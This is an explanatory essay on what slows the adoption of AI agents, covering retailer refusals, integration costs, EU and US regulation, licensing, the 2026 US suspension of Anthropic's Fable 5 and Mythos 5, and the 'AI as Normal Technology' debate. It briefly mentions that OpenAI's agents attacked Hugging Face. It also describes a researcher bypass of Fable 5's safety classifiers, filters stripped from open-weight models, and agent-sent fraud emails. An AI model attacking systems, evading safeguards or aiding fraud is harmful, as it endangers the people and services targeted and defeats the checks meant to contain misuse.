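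Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see passwords. Amazon also complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages. This suggests a commercial motive, since shoppers who never see the recommendations can't buy from them. In the Perplexity case, the appeals court found Amazon's security concerns unconvincing on the evidence so far. A company that refuses an agent may be protecting its customers, its sales or both, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

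These refusals are common, but they explain only part of why so few people shop through agents. 凤凰网 reports that in a test of 200 websites, about half of the large retailers and popular brands did not let an AI assistant complete a purchase. Agents made only 0.4 per cent of online purchases worldwide. Even if opening every shop to them tripled that share, it would be just over 1 per cent. Customers also have doubts. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54 per cent of American adults have used AI for a shopping task, but only 23 per cent trust it to handle the transaction. They have some reason for caution, because when the payment company Visa gave 15 shopping tasks to 22 models, 42.8 per cent of the runs failed.

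### Can agents do the fitting themselves?

Agents are good at writing software, so they could write the connections they need. An agent could build the link between the manufacturer's orders and its old delivery system much faster than a contractor could. If the old system has no way to exchange data, the agent could read the screen and click the buttons as the clerk does. Shared standards also help. For example, the Model Context Protocol gives agents a common way to connect to tools and data, so developers don't have to invent one for each product.

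Capable agents should make access to data and old systems much cheaper. They could also recover some of the knowledge that staff never documented, because an agent can read ten years of emails and notice that one supplier always refunds the difference on its pallets. But an agent can't learn from emails what staff never mentioned in them.

The other costs should fall less. An agent can draft its own permissions, but a person still has to decide whether to grant them, since limits that an agent sets for itself offer little protection. Blycha and colleagues argue that the connection standards can show that an agent had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it authority. They are promoting their own system to fill this gap, but the distinction is sound. An agent can also propose a new way to organise the finance department, but managers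 must still choose it and persuade the staff. Somebody also has to check the connection software that the agent writes.

The table divides the $500,000 into invented but plausible amounts, then supposes that agents do as much of the fitting as they can.

| Part of the set-up | Cost now | Cost if agents help |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data and old systems | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Permissions and security | $60,000 | $60,000 |
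| Unwritten knowledge | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Redesign of the work | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Tests and checks | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| Consent | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Total | $500,000 | $280,000 |
| Invoices needed to recover it | 100,000 | 56,000 |

Cutting the largest cost by 90 per cent lowers the total by just over a third, and all the savings together lower it by 44 per cent. This is the ten-step problem applied to money instead of time. If agents also repaired their own connections and upkeep fell from $100,000 to $30,000 a year, the company with 10,000 invoices would start saving money, but at $20,000 a year it would need 14 years to recover the set-up cost.

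Agents can work through screens built for people to get round a firm's own old systems, but banks and shops may object when agents do the same on their websites. JPMorgan and Amazon have tried to stop agents from signing in as customers. Even when a site lets an agent in, the agent may fail to complete its task. Muse failed to buy windscreen wipers from the car-parts chain AutoZone, waited 17 hours, and then suggested that the user order them from Amazon.

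A new company can avoid some of these costs, much as the owner of a new factory could put a motor on every machine from the start. The one company at level 3 in *Agentic AI in Industry* kept its work on a single cloud platform and had few old systems to connect. Several of its agents worked together in production, but people still had to check whether the results made sense.

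## Regulation, licensing and models withheld from release

A government can bar an agent from a whole line of work or order its developer to switch it off, while banks and shops can only keep it off their own systems. The four kinds of legal rule that matter most restrict agents to very different degrees.

| Mechanism | Example | Effect on an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | Medical devices | Forbids the agent until a regulator approves it, sometimes with conditions on its use |
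| Duties during use | The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems | Adds cost but seldom forbids unattended operation |
| Work reserved to licensed people | Law and medicine | Forbids unattended use for the reserved tasks, but a licensed person may use the agent |
| Order against a particular model | The US directive of June 2026 | Forbids any agent that runs on the model, for everyone the order covers |

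### Approval before sale

A company usually needs a regulator's approval before it can legally sell software that diagnoses or treats patients, however well the software works. The regulator can also attach conditions to its approval. Hospitals using Sedasys, for example, had to keep an anaesthesia professional on site.

Regulators can approve an AI system without requiring a person to check each decision. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of a diabetic patient's retinas and decides whether the patient should see an eye specialist, without needing a doctor to interpret the images. In a trial of 900 patients, it correctly identified about 87 per cent of those with more than mild disease and 90 per cent of those without it. Those error rates would be far too high for an agent that pays bills, but many people with diabetes skip their regular eye examinations and would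 often have had no test otherwise.

American developers can sometimes avoid the FDA's approval process by leaving the decision to a doctor. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that makes recommendations to health professionals does not count as a medical device, provided the professional can review the basis for each recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. An agent that reads a patient's notes and suggests a drug might therefore go on sale without FDA review, but the same agent would need approval to choose the drug without a doctor.

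Frequent updates are harder to fit into the FDA's system. The agency lets manufacturers get advance approval for changes they can describe, but a company that builds its agent on someone else's general-purpose model may not know how the next version will behave.

### Duties during use

The European Union's AI Act bans a few uses of AI and classes others as high-risk, including screening job applicants, grading students and assessing people for credit. The Act's duties depend on what the software is used for, whether or not it is an agent. Workday's screening tools would count as high-risk, but a bookkeeper's payments agent would not. Nor would Allianz's pet insurance software, because the high-risk insurance category covers only pricing and risk assessment for life and health policies.

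The developer of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, document how it works, make it keep logs and test its accuracy. It also has to design the system so that a person can understand its output, override it and stop it. The business that uses the system must assign someone competent to oversee it. The Act does not generally require that person to approve each action, so an agent could sort thousands of job applications while a supervisor watched for problems. One exception is software that identifies people remotely, for example from their faces, where two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

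Companies were supposed to meet these duties from 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as applicant screening, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. The technical standards that companies needed to prove their compliance were late, and so were the national bodies that would assess it. Cooley points out that other parts of the Act kept their dates. Since August 2026, for example, developers of new chatbots have had to make sure users know they are dealing with AI.

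A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. This gives a company a reason to launch an agent before December 2027 and avoid changing it much afterwards. The company could end up keeping an outdated model because replacing it might count as a significant change. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

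The 2026 changes also strengthened enforcement against developers that build agents on their own models. The EU's AI Office will supervise most of these agents directly. It can inspect a company's premises, demand access to the system and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover if the company refuses to cooperate. The threat of these penalties gives developers a stronger reason to fulfil their duties, but an agent remains legal if its developer does so.

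### Work reserved to licensed people

In the United States, only licensed lawyers may represent clients in court, and only licensed clinicians may prescribe drugs. An AI agent cannot hold a licence. A company that sold an agent to the public as a lawyer could face legal action for practising without a licence, but a lawyer may use the same agent as a tool.

Some states have passed laws that reserve certain decisions and services for licensed professionals rather than AI. Since 2025 California has barred health insurers from letting software refuse, delay or reduce treatment on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional has to make that decision. Illinois banned AI from conducting therapy in August 2025, though therapists may still use it for administrative work. Allianz has voluntarily adopted a practice similar to California's for food-spoilage claims, sending potential rejections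 to experienced handlers.

Much of a profession's work falls outside these rules. A law firm can let an agent search old contracts, sort documents and write first drafts, as long as a lawyer takes responsibility for the result. States can also relax the rules. In January 2026 Utah announced a trial in which software from Doctronic renews some prescriptions without a doctor, once doctors have reviewed the first 250 in each class of medicine. Finding no mistakes in 250 independent cases would give 95 per cent confidence that the error rate was below about 1.2 per cent.

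### Whether a signature is enough

A licensing rule might make little practical difference if an agent can do the work and a licensed person can sign it. Lawyers have long signed documents that their juniors wrote. Whether the same arrangement works for agents depends on what the rule requires of the signer.

Some rules mainly ensure that a licensed person is responsible for the work, and a signature does this even if it doesn't improve the work. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers submitted a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The signature on the brief did not prevent the error, but the judge knew whom to hold responsible and fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

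Other rules require the person to make a real decision. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the process was meant to speed up payment for routine tests. If the figure is right, the doctors signed the refusals without using any medical judgement.

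The EU's highest court has been less willing to accept decisions that people make in name only. European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing. The German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the court ruled that calculating a score was itself an automated decision if the banks relied heavily on that score.

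The AI Act has a similar limit. An agent that only prepares material for a person's decision can be exempt from the high-risk category, though its developer still has to register it. The exemption does not apply to software that profiles individuals, so an agent that ranks job applicants by their personal qualities remains high-risk even if a manager makes every final choice.

When a licensing rule requires a professional to sign an agent's work, and she reads the work before signing, her reading time limits how much the agent can do. Suppose a lawyer needs four hours to write a contract, or 20 minutes to check one that an agent has written. In an eight-hour day she can finish two contracts alone or 24 with the agent, and a faster agent would not raise the 24. The rule adds 20 minutes to each contract but does not stop her from using the agent.

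If a lawyer signs each contract after ten seconds, she can get through 2,880 in an eight-hour day, and the agent is effectively working unattended. The risk to her licence is a strong reason not to do this, because she would lose her livelihood with it. A lawsuit may be a weaker deterrent, since a small firm with few assets may have little to lose from one.

A signature does not help when a government acts against the model itself. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the United States' use of export controls against a particular frontier model in June 2026 as the first that the law firm knew of. Anthropic had already restricted a similar model on its own initiative.

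### A model for selected defenders

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. The model was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software and working out how to exploit them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, it had already found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

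Anthropic gave a group of partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, access to Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair such weaknesses first. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The company committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plans to make the model generally available.

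About 200 firms had access to the model by June, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Anthropic had deployed the model as California's SB 53 defines the term, though hardly anyone could use it.

Anthropic gave up sales by withholding its strongest model from most of its customers, which suggests that its concern about the model's dangers was more than publicity, although calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises it.

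The US government had no formal system for reviewing such models until 2 June, when President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let officials examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The law firm Latham & Watkins emphasises that this was voluntary and did not create a licensing requirement. According to a commentary published by Mondaq, however, taking part might be nearly compulsory in practice, because a developer that refused could attract national security scrutiny.

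### Three days on general release

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of Glasswing partners. Anthropic used classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and answers, to decide which Fable 5 queries to pass to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. A strict filter has this drawback whenever attackers are rare. Suppose 100 out of 10 million requests are dangerous, and a classifier blocks 99 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the others. It stops 99 dangerous requests and about 100,000 harmless ones.

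On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign nationals, so it withdrew both models from every customer. Its other models stayed available.

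The order also affected companies that had built agents on the models. Greenberg Traurig warned that a company might break export rules if a foreign employee used an internal agent that sent requests to Fable 5, even if the employee never logged in to Claude. Software that automatically switched to the newest model increased the risk, because the company might not know which model its agent was using.

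### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objection

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. It said it was worried about misuse by military and intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official also blamed the company for not taking requests to fix the problem seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic said that the first call contained no details, only a request to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes, and that the company had never refused to fix anything. Both accounts come from unnamed people with an interest in the dispute.

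The two sides also disagreed about how serious the discovery was. FOX Business reported that it gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes it as a narrow bypass that allowed only routine defensive work. When the company tested weaker models, several of them, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese family of open-weight models, found the same software flaws. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it named the models, so other researchers could check the claim.

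Even if Anthropic was right, the comparison did not fully answer the government's concern, because a harmless result can still reveal a weakness in the safeguards, and officials could not rule out that someone would find a worse one. Anthropic replied that every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses, so applying the same standard to all would essentially halt new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

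*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two grounds for restricting a model. A government could restrict a model only if it lets an adversary do something that existing tools do not. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would not meet that test. Or a government could restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. The second ground is easier to apply, because officials don't need to know what every other model can do, and they don't have to wait for proof while the ability spreads. But it could cover nearly every frontier model, and Commerce did not restrict Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although both had found the same flaws when Anthropic tested them.

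Hoefer's main criticism is that the government had published no standard linking test results to restrictions. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft standard would score a bypass partly by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, which is closer to the first approach and to Anthropic's side of the argument.

The legal basis for the order was also uncertain. The Commerce Department can tell a company that it needs a licence to export a particular item, and giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. But someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, not the model's code or weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department's earlier guidance did not treat potential access to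 technology as a release of it.

The Commerce Department could argue that foreign developers can train their own models on Claude's answers, so giving them access leaks some of the technology. According to the essay, this is a stretch, because for ordinary software, export rules do not count the possibility of such laborious copying as a release. The letter also covered all foreign nationals, although the rule it relied on was about military-intelligence users from certain countries. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June.

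### Clearance in stages

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, more than 100 according to a source cited in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). The government did not explain how it would vet them. Fable 5 remained unavailable even though it had more safeguards. This may be because officials trusted a short list of known users more than they trusted filters on a model open to everyone.

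Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Commerce kept the option of reimposing the controls. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests, which made the product slightly less useful to customers.

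The government's order kept Fable 5 off the market for 19 days. Anthropic had itself chosen to keep models of this kind from the public for nine weeks, from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the release of Fable 5.

OpenAI accepted a similar restriction without a formal order. On 26 June it gave a small group of partners access to its new GPT-5.6 models, after the government asked it to delay a wider release. Quartz (2026) reported that there were about 20 partners, and The Next Web (2026) reported that the government approved each one individually. The government was concerned partly about the hacking abilities of Sol, the strongest of the three models. OpenAI said Sol was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at reliably carrying out complete attacks.

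OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argued that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". The administration approved a general release after a Commerce Department testing centre evaluated the models, and the release began on 9 July.

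OpenAI agreed to the delay two weeks after the government forced its rival's products off the market, and may have felt it had little choice. *Anthropic’s Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026) describes the result as essentially a licensing regime that the government denies having, with officials apparently making up the rules as they went. The June executive order had expressly stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

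By autumn, Anthropic was again selling its newest models to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on 1 September that Fable 5.1 was generally available, while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* announced much the same arrangement for those models. The lasting restriction was therefore close to the one Anthropic had chosen in April, in that only organisations it had approved could use the least protected version.

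### What a government can switch off

Fable 5 is a hosted model, which means it runs on computers that its developer or a cloud company controls, and customers reach it over the internet. Anthropic could therefore withdraw it worldwide within hours. Every agent that depended on it then had to stop or switch to another model. A firm that handled 50 tasks a day and wanted 300 clean trials of the replacement would have needed at least six days, about half of the suspension.

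The order had much less effect inside Anthropic, because it left the company's American employees free to use both models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that restricting a model just before release does not slow the development of stronger ones. It also criticises the government for cutting off foreign safety institutes and cyber defenders. The European Union negotiated for weeks before Anthropic offered it access to Mythos, then lost that access within days. Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch".

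A government has much less control over an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. It can forbid companies in its own country to use the model and order websites to remove the files, but copies elsewhere will keep working. Forrest (2026), in *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released*, warns that orders issued after release may not work for open-source models. Anthropic added a new classifier to Fable 5, but a developer cannot do this for copies it does not control. Kahn notes that users can remove such filters from an open model and overcome the refusals built into it.

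If Kimi K2.7 could produce the same results as Fable 5 in the Amazon report, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep that ability from attackers, though it may have kept stronger abilities from them. One security firm reportedly thought that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, had matched Mythos, but Kahn found no sign that GLM-5.2 could combine software flaws into a working attack on its own, as Mythos could. He expected an open model to do this within months, so any benefit from the delay depended partly on how quickly defenders fixed their systems.

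The order also gave businesses a reason to consider open models, which no developer can withdraw once they are downloaded. Kahn reports that many more American companies were talking about open models after the suspension, though this is weak evidence that they switched. A company that downloaded one would no longer depend on Anthropic to keep its service running. But the most capable open models were Chinese, and the US government might still forbid American firms to use them.

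## Whether the barriers will last as agents improve

Some barriers should last longer than others. The US government lifted its controls on Fable 5 within three weeks, but American law still lets only licensed clinicians prescribe drugs, and a better model does not change that law. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the barriers as a whole to slow AI's effects for decades, however good the technology becomes.

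### The argument in "AI as Normal Technology"

Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute makes an argument with roughly five steps:

1. AI changes society when people use it, not when someone invents it.
2. Where mistakes are dangerous, concern for safety holds back use.
3. Elsewhere, people and organisations can change their habits only so fast.
4. Earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, took decades to spread.
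5. AI will therefore take decades too.

The argument that these barriers will last does not depend on AI progress slowing down. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, says that a new model, whether disappointing or impressive, is no reason to accept or reject its view.

The argument is also partly advice, since the guide says that many limits on AI's power are, and should be, external to the AI systems. This makes the forecast harder to test, because a society that ignored the advice might see faster change, which wouldn't show that the advice was wrong.

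### AI companies that are their own customers

The AI Futures Project, known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly overtakes people, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that three users matter far more than the rest: AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company has skilled staff and few regulations to satisfy, and it doesn't have to find a buyer. If its agents help to build better agents, which then build even better ones (a process researchers call recursive self-improvement), AI could become extremely capable before most businesses have adopted it.

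AI companies adopt their own agents quickly. In *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*, the investor Tunguz relays OpenAI's figures for its research staff. The median researcher spent $14 a day on running models in late March and more than $600 a day by mid-August. Agents worked 3.14 workdays for every eight-hour human shift. These figures measure activity, so they don't show that research results grew fortyfold along with spending.

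Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improvement in a laboratory would not remove the obstacles outside it. A new drug would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients. But in a footnote to their guide, they acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to AI researchers, Narayanan said that the framework holds unless self-improvement or a similar break with the past occurs.

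They have also begun to test how close that break is. Their team gives agents a few thousand dollars and a machine-learning problem that human researchers have studied but not yet published on. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' first papers. This is evidence against agents replacing researchers on open-ended questions. It is weaker evidence against rapid progress, because Narayanan accepts that self-improvement could soon make models much faster and more efficient in areas where a computer can check the result.

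The reply about clinical trials also explains delays in benefits better than it explains risks inside an AI laboratory. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although no customer had adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor can still say that harm comes from use if "use" includes internal deployment, but slow adoption by hospitals and banks is not evidence about that kind of use. Their essay also explicitly excludes military AI, and the military is another of the AI Futures Project's three key users.

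### Cautious hospitals and impatient doctors

As evidence that safety concerns slow adoption, the essay cites about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still rely on decades-old statistical methods. The essay also describes a tool from the medical-records company Epic meant to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on the doctor's diagnosis.

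The AI Futures Project thinks these examples belong to an earlier period, when a hospital had to buy and install a separate system for each purpose. A doctor can now open a chatbot without asking the hospital. The project cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer with an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 per cent of doctors used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023. The figure in the objection is so much higher that the two surveys probably asked different questions or reached different kinds of doctors. If the higher figure is right, it counts against the claim that doctors are slow to use AI. They could still be slow to hand over decisions, because a doctor who consults a chatbot and then decides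 has not let an agent act unattended.

Competition could still push clinics to let agents decide, if those that do can charge less. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such races are common, but say regulation ended earlier ones, such as those in steamboats and meatpacking, by making companies pay for poor safety. They add that the safer of four self-driving car developers (Waymo, Cruise, Tesla and Uber) did better commercially, and they believe safety was part of the reason. Four companies are too few to establish that, and General Motors gave cost and competition as its reasons for abandoning Cruise's robotaxis.

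In their essay, they also concede that step-by-step human approval, a safeguard many firms now rely on, may not survive competition. If a person has to approve every action, they write, the approval usually becomes a rubber stamp or the arrangement is "outcompeted by a less safe solution". They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs.

### Eight times the code, 30 per cent more releases

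Factories had to rebuild before they gained much from electricity, but a company can give every customer a better software agent overnight, without any new building. Programmers have moved fast. Most of the more than 300 software developers Newport surveyed in *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* described a shift from writing code to instructing agents.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, but say that writing code was never what held software back. Their June 2026 essay *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* divides the job into deciding what to build, executing the plan, and delivering a product that someone will take responsibility for. Agents have mainly sped up execution. The essay cites a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub in which agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30 per cent more releases.

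If one part of the job goes eight times faster and total output rises by 30 per cent, Amdahl's law implies that the part took up about 26 per cent of the original time. Making it instantaneous would raise output by only 36 per cent over the original level. These figures are approximate, because agents may write longer code for the same result and a release may contain more than it used to. But 26 per cent is close to Narayanan's estimate of about a third.

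The calculation changes if agents take over the deciding and delivering as well. If they did 80 per cent of the whole job eight times faster, output would more than triple. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) sees no reason why AI could not do any human task, including managing other AIs. Companies could pay people to record themselves at work and train the next model on the recordings.

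Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people stay in those parts of the job because someone has to answer for the product, not because AI lacks the ability, and that society can insist through law and custom that this be a person. Their argument is only partly convincing, because a court can hold a company responsible for its software without requiring anyone to read the code. A company might therefore stop reading it where faults would cost it little. In the same essay, they also say that today's AI is too unreliable to write critical software unchecked, and better agents would weaken that barrier.

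### Decades or years

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique published in 2026, argues that AI is more like search engines, smartphones and social media, which spread in years, than like electricity or the personal computer. It grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be completely right about diffusion. It objects mainly to the conclusion that AI is therefore normal, arguing that slow institutions are evidence about institutions rather than about AI.

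Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people don't necessarily use the tools they have access to. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users tried one on any given day. But their guide also reports that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. This suggests that the low use was partly due to a badly placed menu, a problem that a software update fixed, and not only to slow-changing habits.

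Other delays have no such fix. The guide's example is air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious. Unlike a new menu, which one company can introduce, a new air traffic system requires many organisations to change together.

The law professor Paul Ohm, reviewing the argument for Jotwell in June 2026, thinks the burden of proof lies with people who expect AI to break with history. That is a sensible starting point, but there have been only a handful of general-purpose technologies, and none of them could help install itself. "Decades" may be a fair guess for the economy as a whole, but it is a poor guide to when a particular use will spread, and the original essay predicts that the timing will vary between sectors.

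### Which barriers shrink

Narayanan's slides in *AI as Normal Technology* list the limits by stage, from researchers concentrating on the same ideas to laws and social norms. Asking what would reduce a barrier and who can get around it is a more useful way to judge how long it will last.

| Barrier | Does it shrink as agents improve? | Does it shrink with money or time? | How can someone avoid it? | Is it stronger where harm is greater? |
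|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Yes, though proof takes many trials | Yes, through tests, backups and trial records | Human sign-off | Yes |
| Liability | Partly, because fewer errors mean fewer claims | Time brings clearer rulings | Contracts, or having little to lose | Only up to what the user can pay |
| Insurance | Partly, because shared faults remain | Yes, as insurers collect claims data | Bear the loss, or go without cover | Yes |
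| Old systems and scattered data | Yes, substantially | Yes | Start a new company | Not much |
| Redesigned work and staff consent | A little | Mostly with time | Start a new company | Not much |
| Refusal by banks, shops and websites | No | Yes, if they agree terms | Work only on one's own systems, or pose as a customer | Often, but commercial motives matter too |
| Approval and licensing | Only if officials accept the evidence or change the rules | Yes, through trials and lobbying | Human sign-off, or another country | Usually |
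| Withheld or suspended model | No, it may grow | Yes, as safeguards improve or rivals catch up | Internal use, or an open-weight model | Yes, but it can block harmless uses too |

The evidence for these entries is under "How reliable an agent must be to work unattended", "Who pays when an agent causes harm", "Whether agents can be insured", "The cost of fitting agents into organisations" and "Regulation, licensing and models withheld from release".

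The barrier in the last row can grow as agents improve, contrary to the usual expectation. For example, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from public release because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software.

In his July talk, Narayanan offered a rule of thumb that an agent can currently be any two of general-purpose, automated and trusted with high stakes, but not all three. This fits the table's first row, and he hopes it will change as reliability improves. However, the rule applies only to owners who would suffer from their agent's mistakes, and some owners would not.

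### Four agents on one model

Suppose that four agents run on the same model, and that each gets one task in a hundred wrong.

The first agent writes code inside a firm, where having a person review a change costs 20 dollars. A fault in an internal report page costs 500 dollars to fix, so the firm can skip the review if fewer than 4 per cent of changes are faulty, and this agent's fault rate is below that. A fault in the program that pays suppliers might cost 200,000 dollars, so a person still reviews the agent's changes to it.

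The firm needs no licence for this and no permission from another company's website. It also bears much of the loss, which gives it a reason to judge the risk honestly, though it could still misjudge it. The June essay cites SWE-chat, a collection of records from volunteers who used coding agents. In those records, code that agents wrote with little supervision introduced security weaknesses at nine times the rate of code written by humans alone. Such weaknesses can go unnoticed long after the code passes its tests.

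The second agent issues refunds for an online shop. If a check costs 3 dollars and a wrong refund loses the whole amount, the agent can handle refunds of up to 300 dollars alone and send larger ones to staff. The shop also needs a daily limit that stops the agent automatically, because the same trick can work many times. If 2,000 customers learned from one post how to get an undeserved 50 dollars, the shop would lose 100,000 dollars. The shop may also tolerate too many wrongful refusals, because they cost it little. Otherwise, the barriers to deploying this agent are mostly money and reliability, and they should shrink quickly.

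The third agent prescribes drugs, and in most of the United States it would need a licensed clinician's approval even if it never made a mistake. A clinician who spends two minutes on each prescription can approve 30 an hour, however good the model is. Utah's trial of automatic renewals shows that a state can relax the rule, but when a state does so depends on officials as well as on the software. Patients can already ask a chatbot which drug to take, and the AI Futures Project notes that some Reddit users recommend this instead of seeing a doctor. But patients still need a valid prescription to buy a restricted drug from a pharmacy.

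The fourth agent sends forged emails for a criminal. Suppose one well-made email in a thousand fools its target, and each success brings in 5,000 dollars. If the agent botches one email in a hundred, the criminal takes in an average of 4.95 dollars per email. If it botches half of them, he still takes in 2.50 dollars per email, far more than the 10 cents each one costs to send. A bookkeeper would not let such an agent handle a client's money, but the criminal can use it because a botched email harms almost no one and the victims bear the losses when an email works.

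Most of the other barriers barely affect criminals, who do not buy insurance or seek licences and who hope to avoid being found and sued. But banks and careful recipients can still block the fraud, and the developer of a hosted model can refuse the request or close the account. Criminals can avoid the developer's controls by using an open-weight model, but they still face the bank's.

Now suppose the next version of the model gets only one task in a thousand wrong. The shop can raise its limit for unattended refunds from 300 to 3,000 dollars, but the firm still has to review changes to its payment program, and the clinic still needs a clinician's signature. The criminal's takings rise by less than 1 per cent. He would gain much more from a new ability, such as breaking into a company's accounts. A developer could withhold that ability, but this would hold the criminal back only until an open-weight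 model had it too.

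## The argument that friction slows dangerous uses

Criminals escape most of the barriers that hold back a bookkeeper or a clinic. Friction could still make AI safer by preventing accidents, or by keeping new abilities out of criminals' hands until other people are ready. The argument that it does so has four premises:

1. Harm grows with the number of agents in use and with how much they do unattended.
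2. Friction falls on the dangerous uses.
3. People use the time gained to prepare.
4. Delay does not store up a larger shock.

### More agents, more harm

Accidents become more common as more firms use agents, at least if the firms that friction keeps out are about as careful as the firms that use them. Shared faults also do more harm when more firms use the same model, because a bad update affects all of them and no one else. Autonomy adds to the damage, since an agent that nobody checks can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices.

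Harm may even grow faster than use when agents react to one another. Doubling the number of trading programs from 10 to 20 raises the number of pairs that could trigger each other from 45 to 190. Automated trading may have contributed to the Flash Crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. But harm can also grow more slowly than use, as in the incident figures Trout and colleagues compiled.

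The number of users matters much less for a harm that a single user can cause. If 50 gangs try to shut down a power grid, and each has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding with a capable agent, at least one is almost certain to succeed. If access limits stop 40 of the gangs, the chance that at least one of the other ten succeeds is still 89 per cent. Friction would have to stop nearly all of the gangs to reduce the risk much, whereas stopping half of the careless bookkeepers would prevent about half of their accidents.

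### The attacks of autumn 2026

Liability and insurance do little to restrain criminals, so this premise depends mostly on developers' access limits. Those limits work only until people can download an open-weight model that can do the same tasks.

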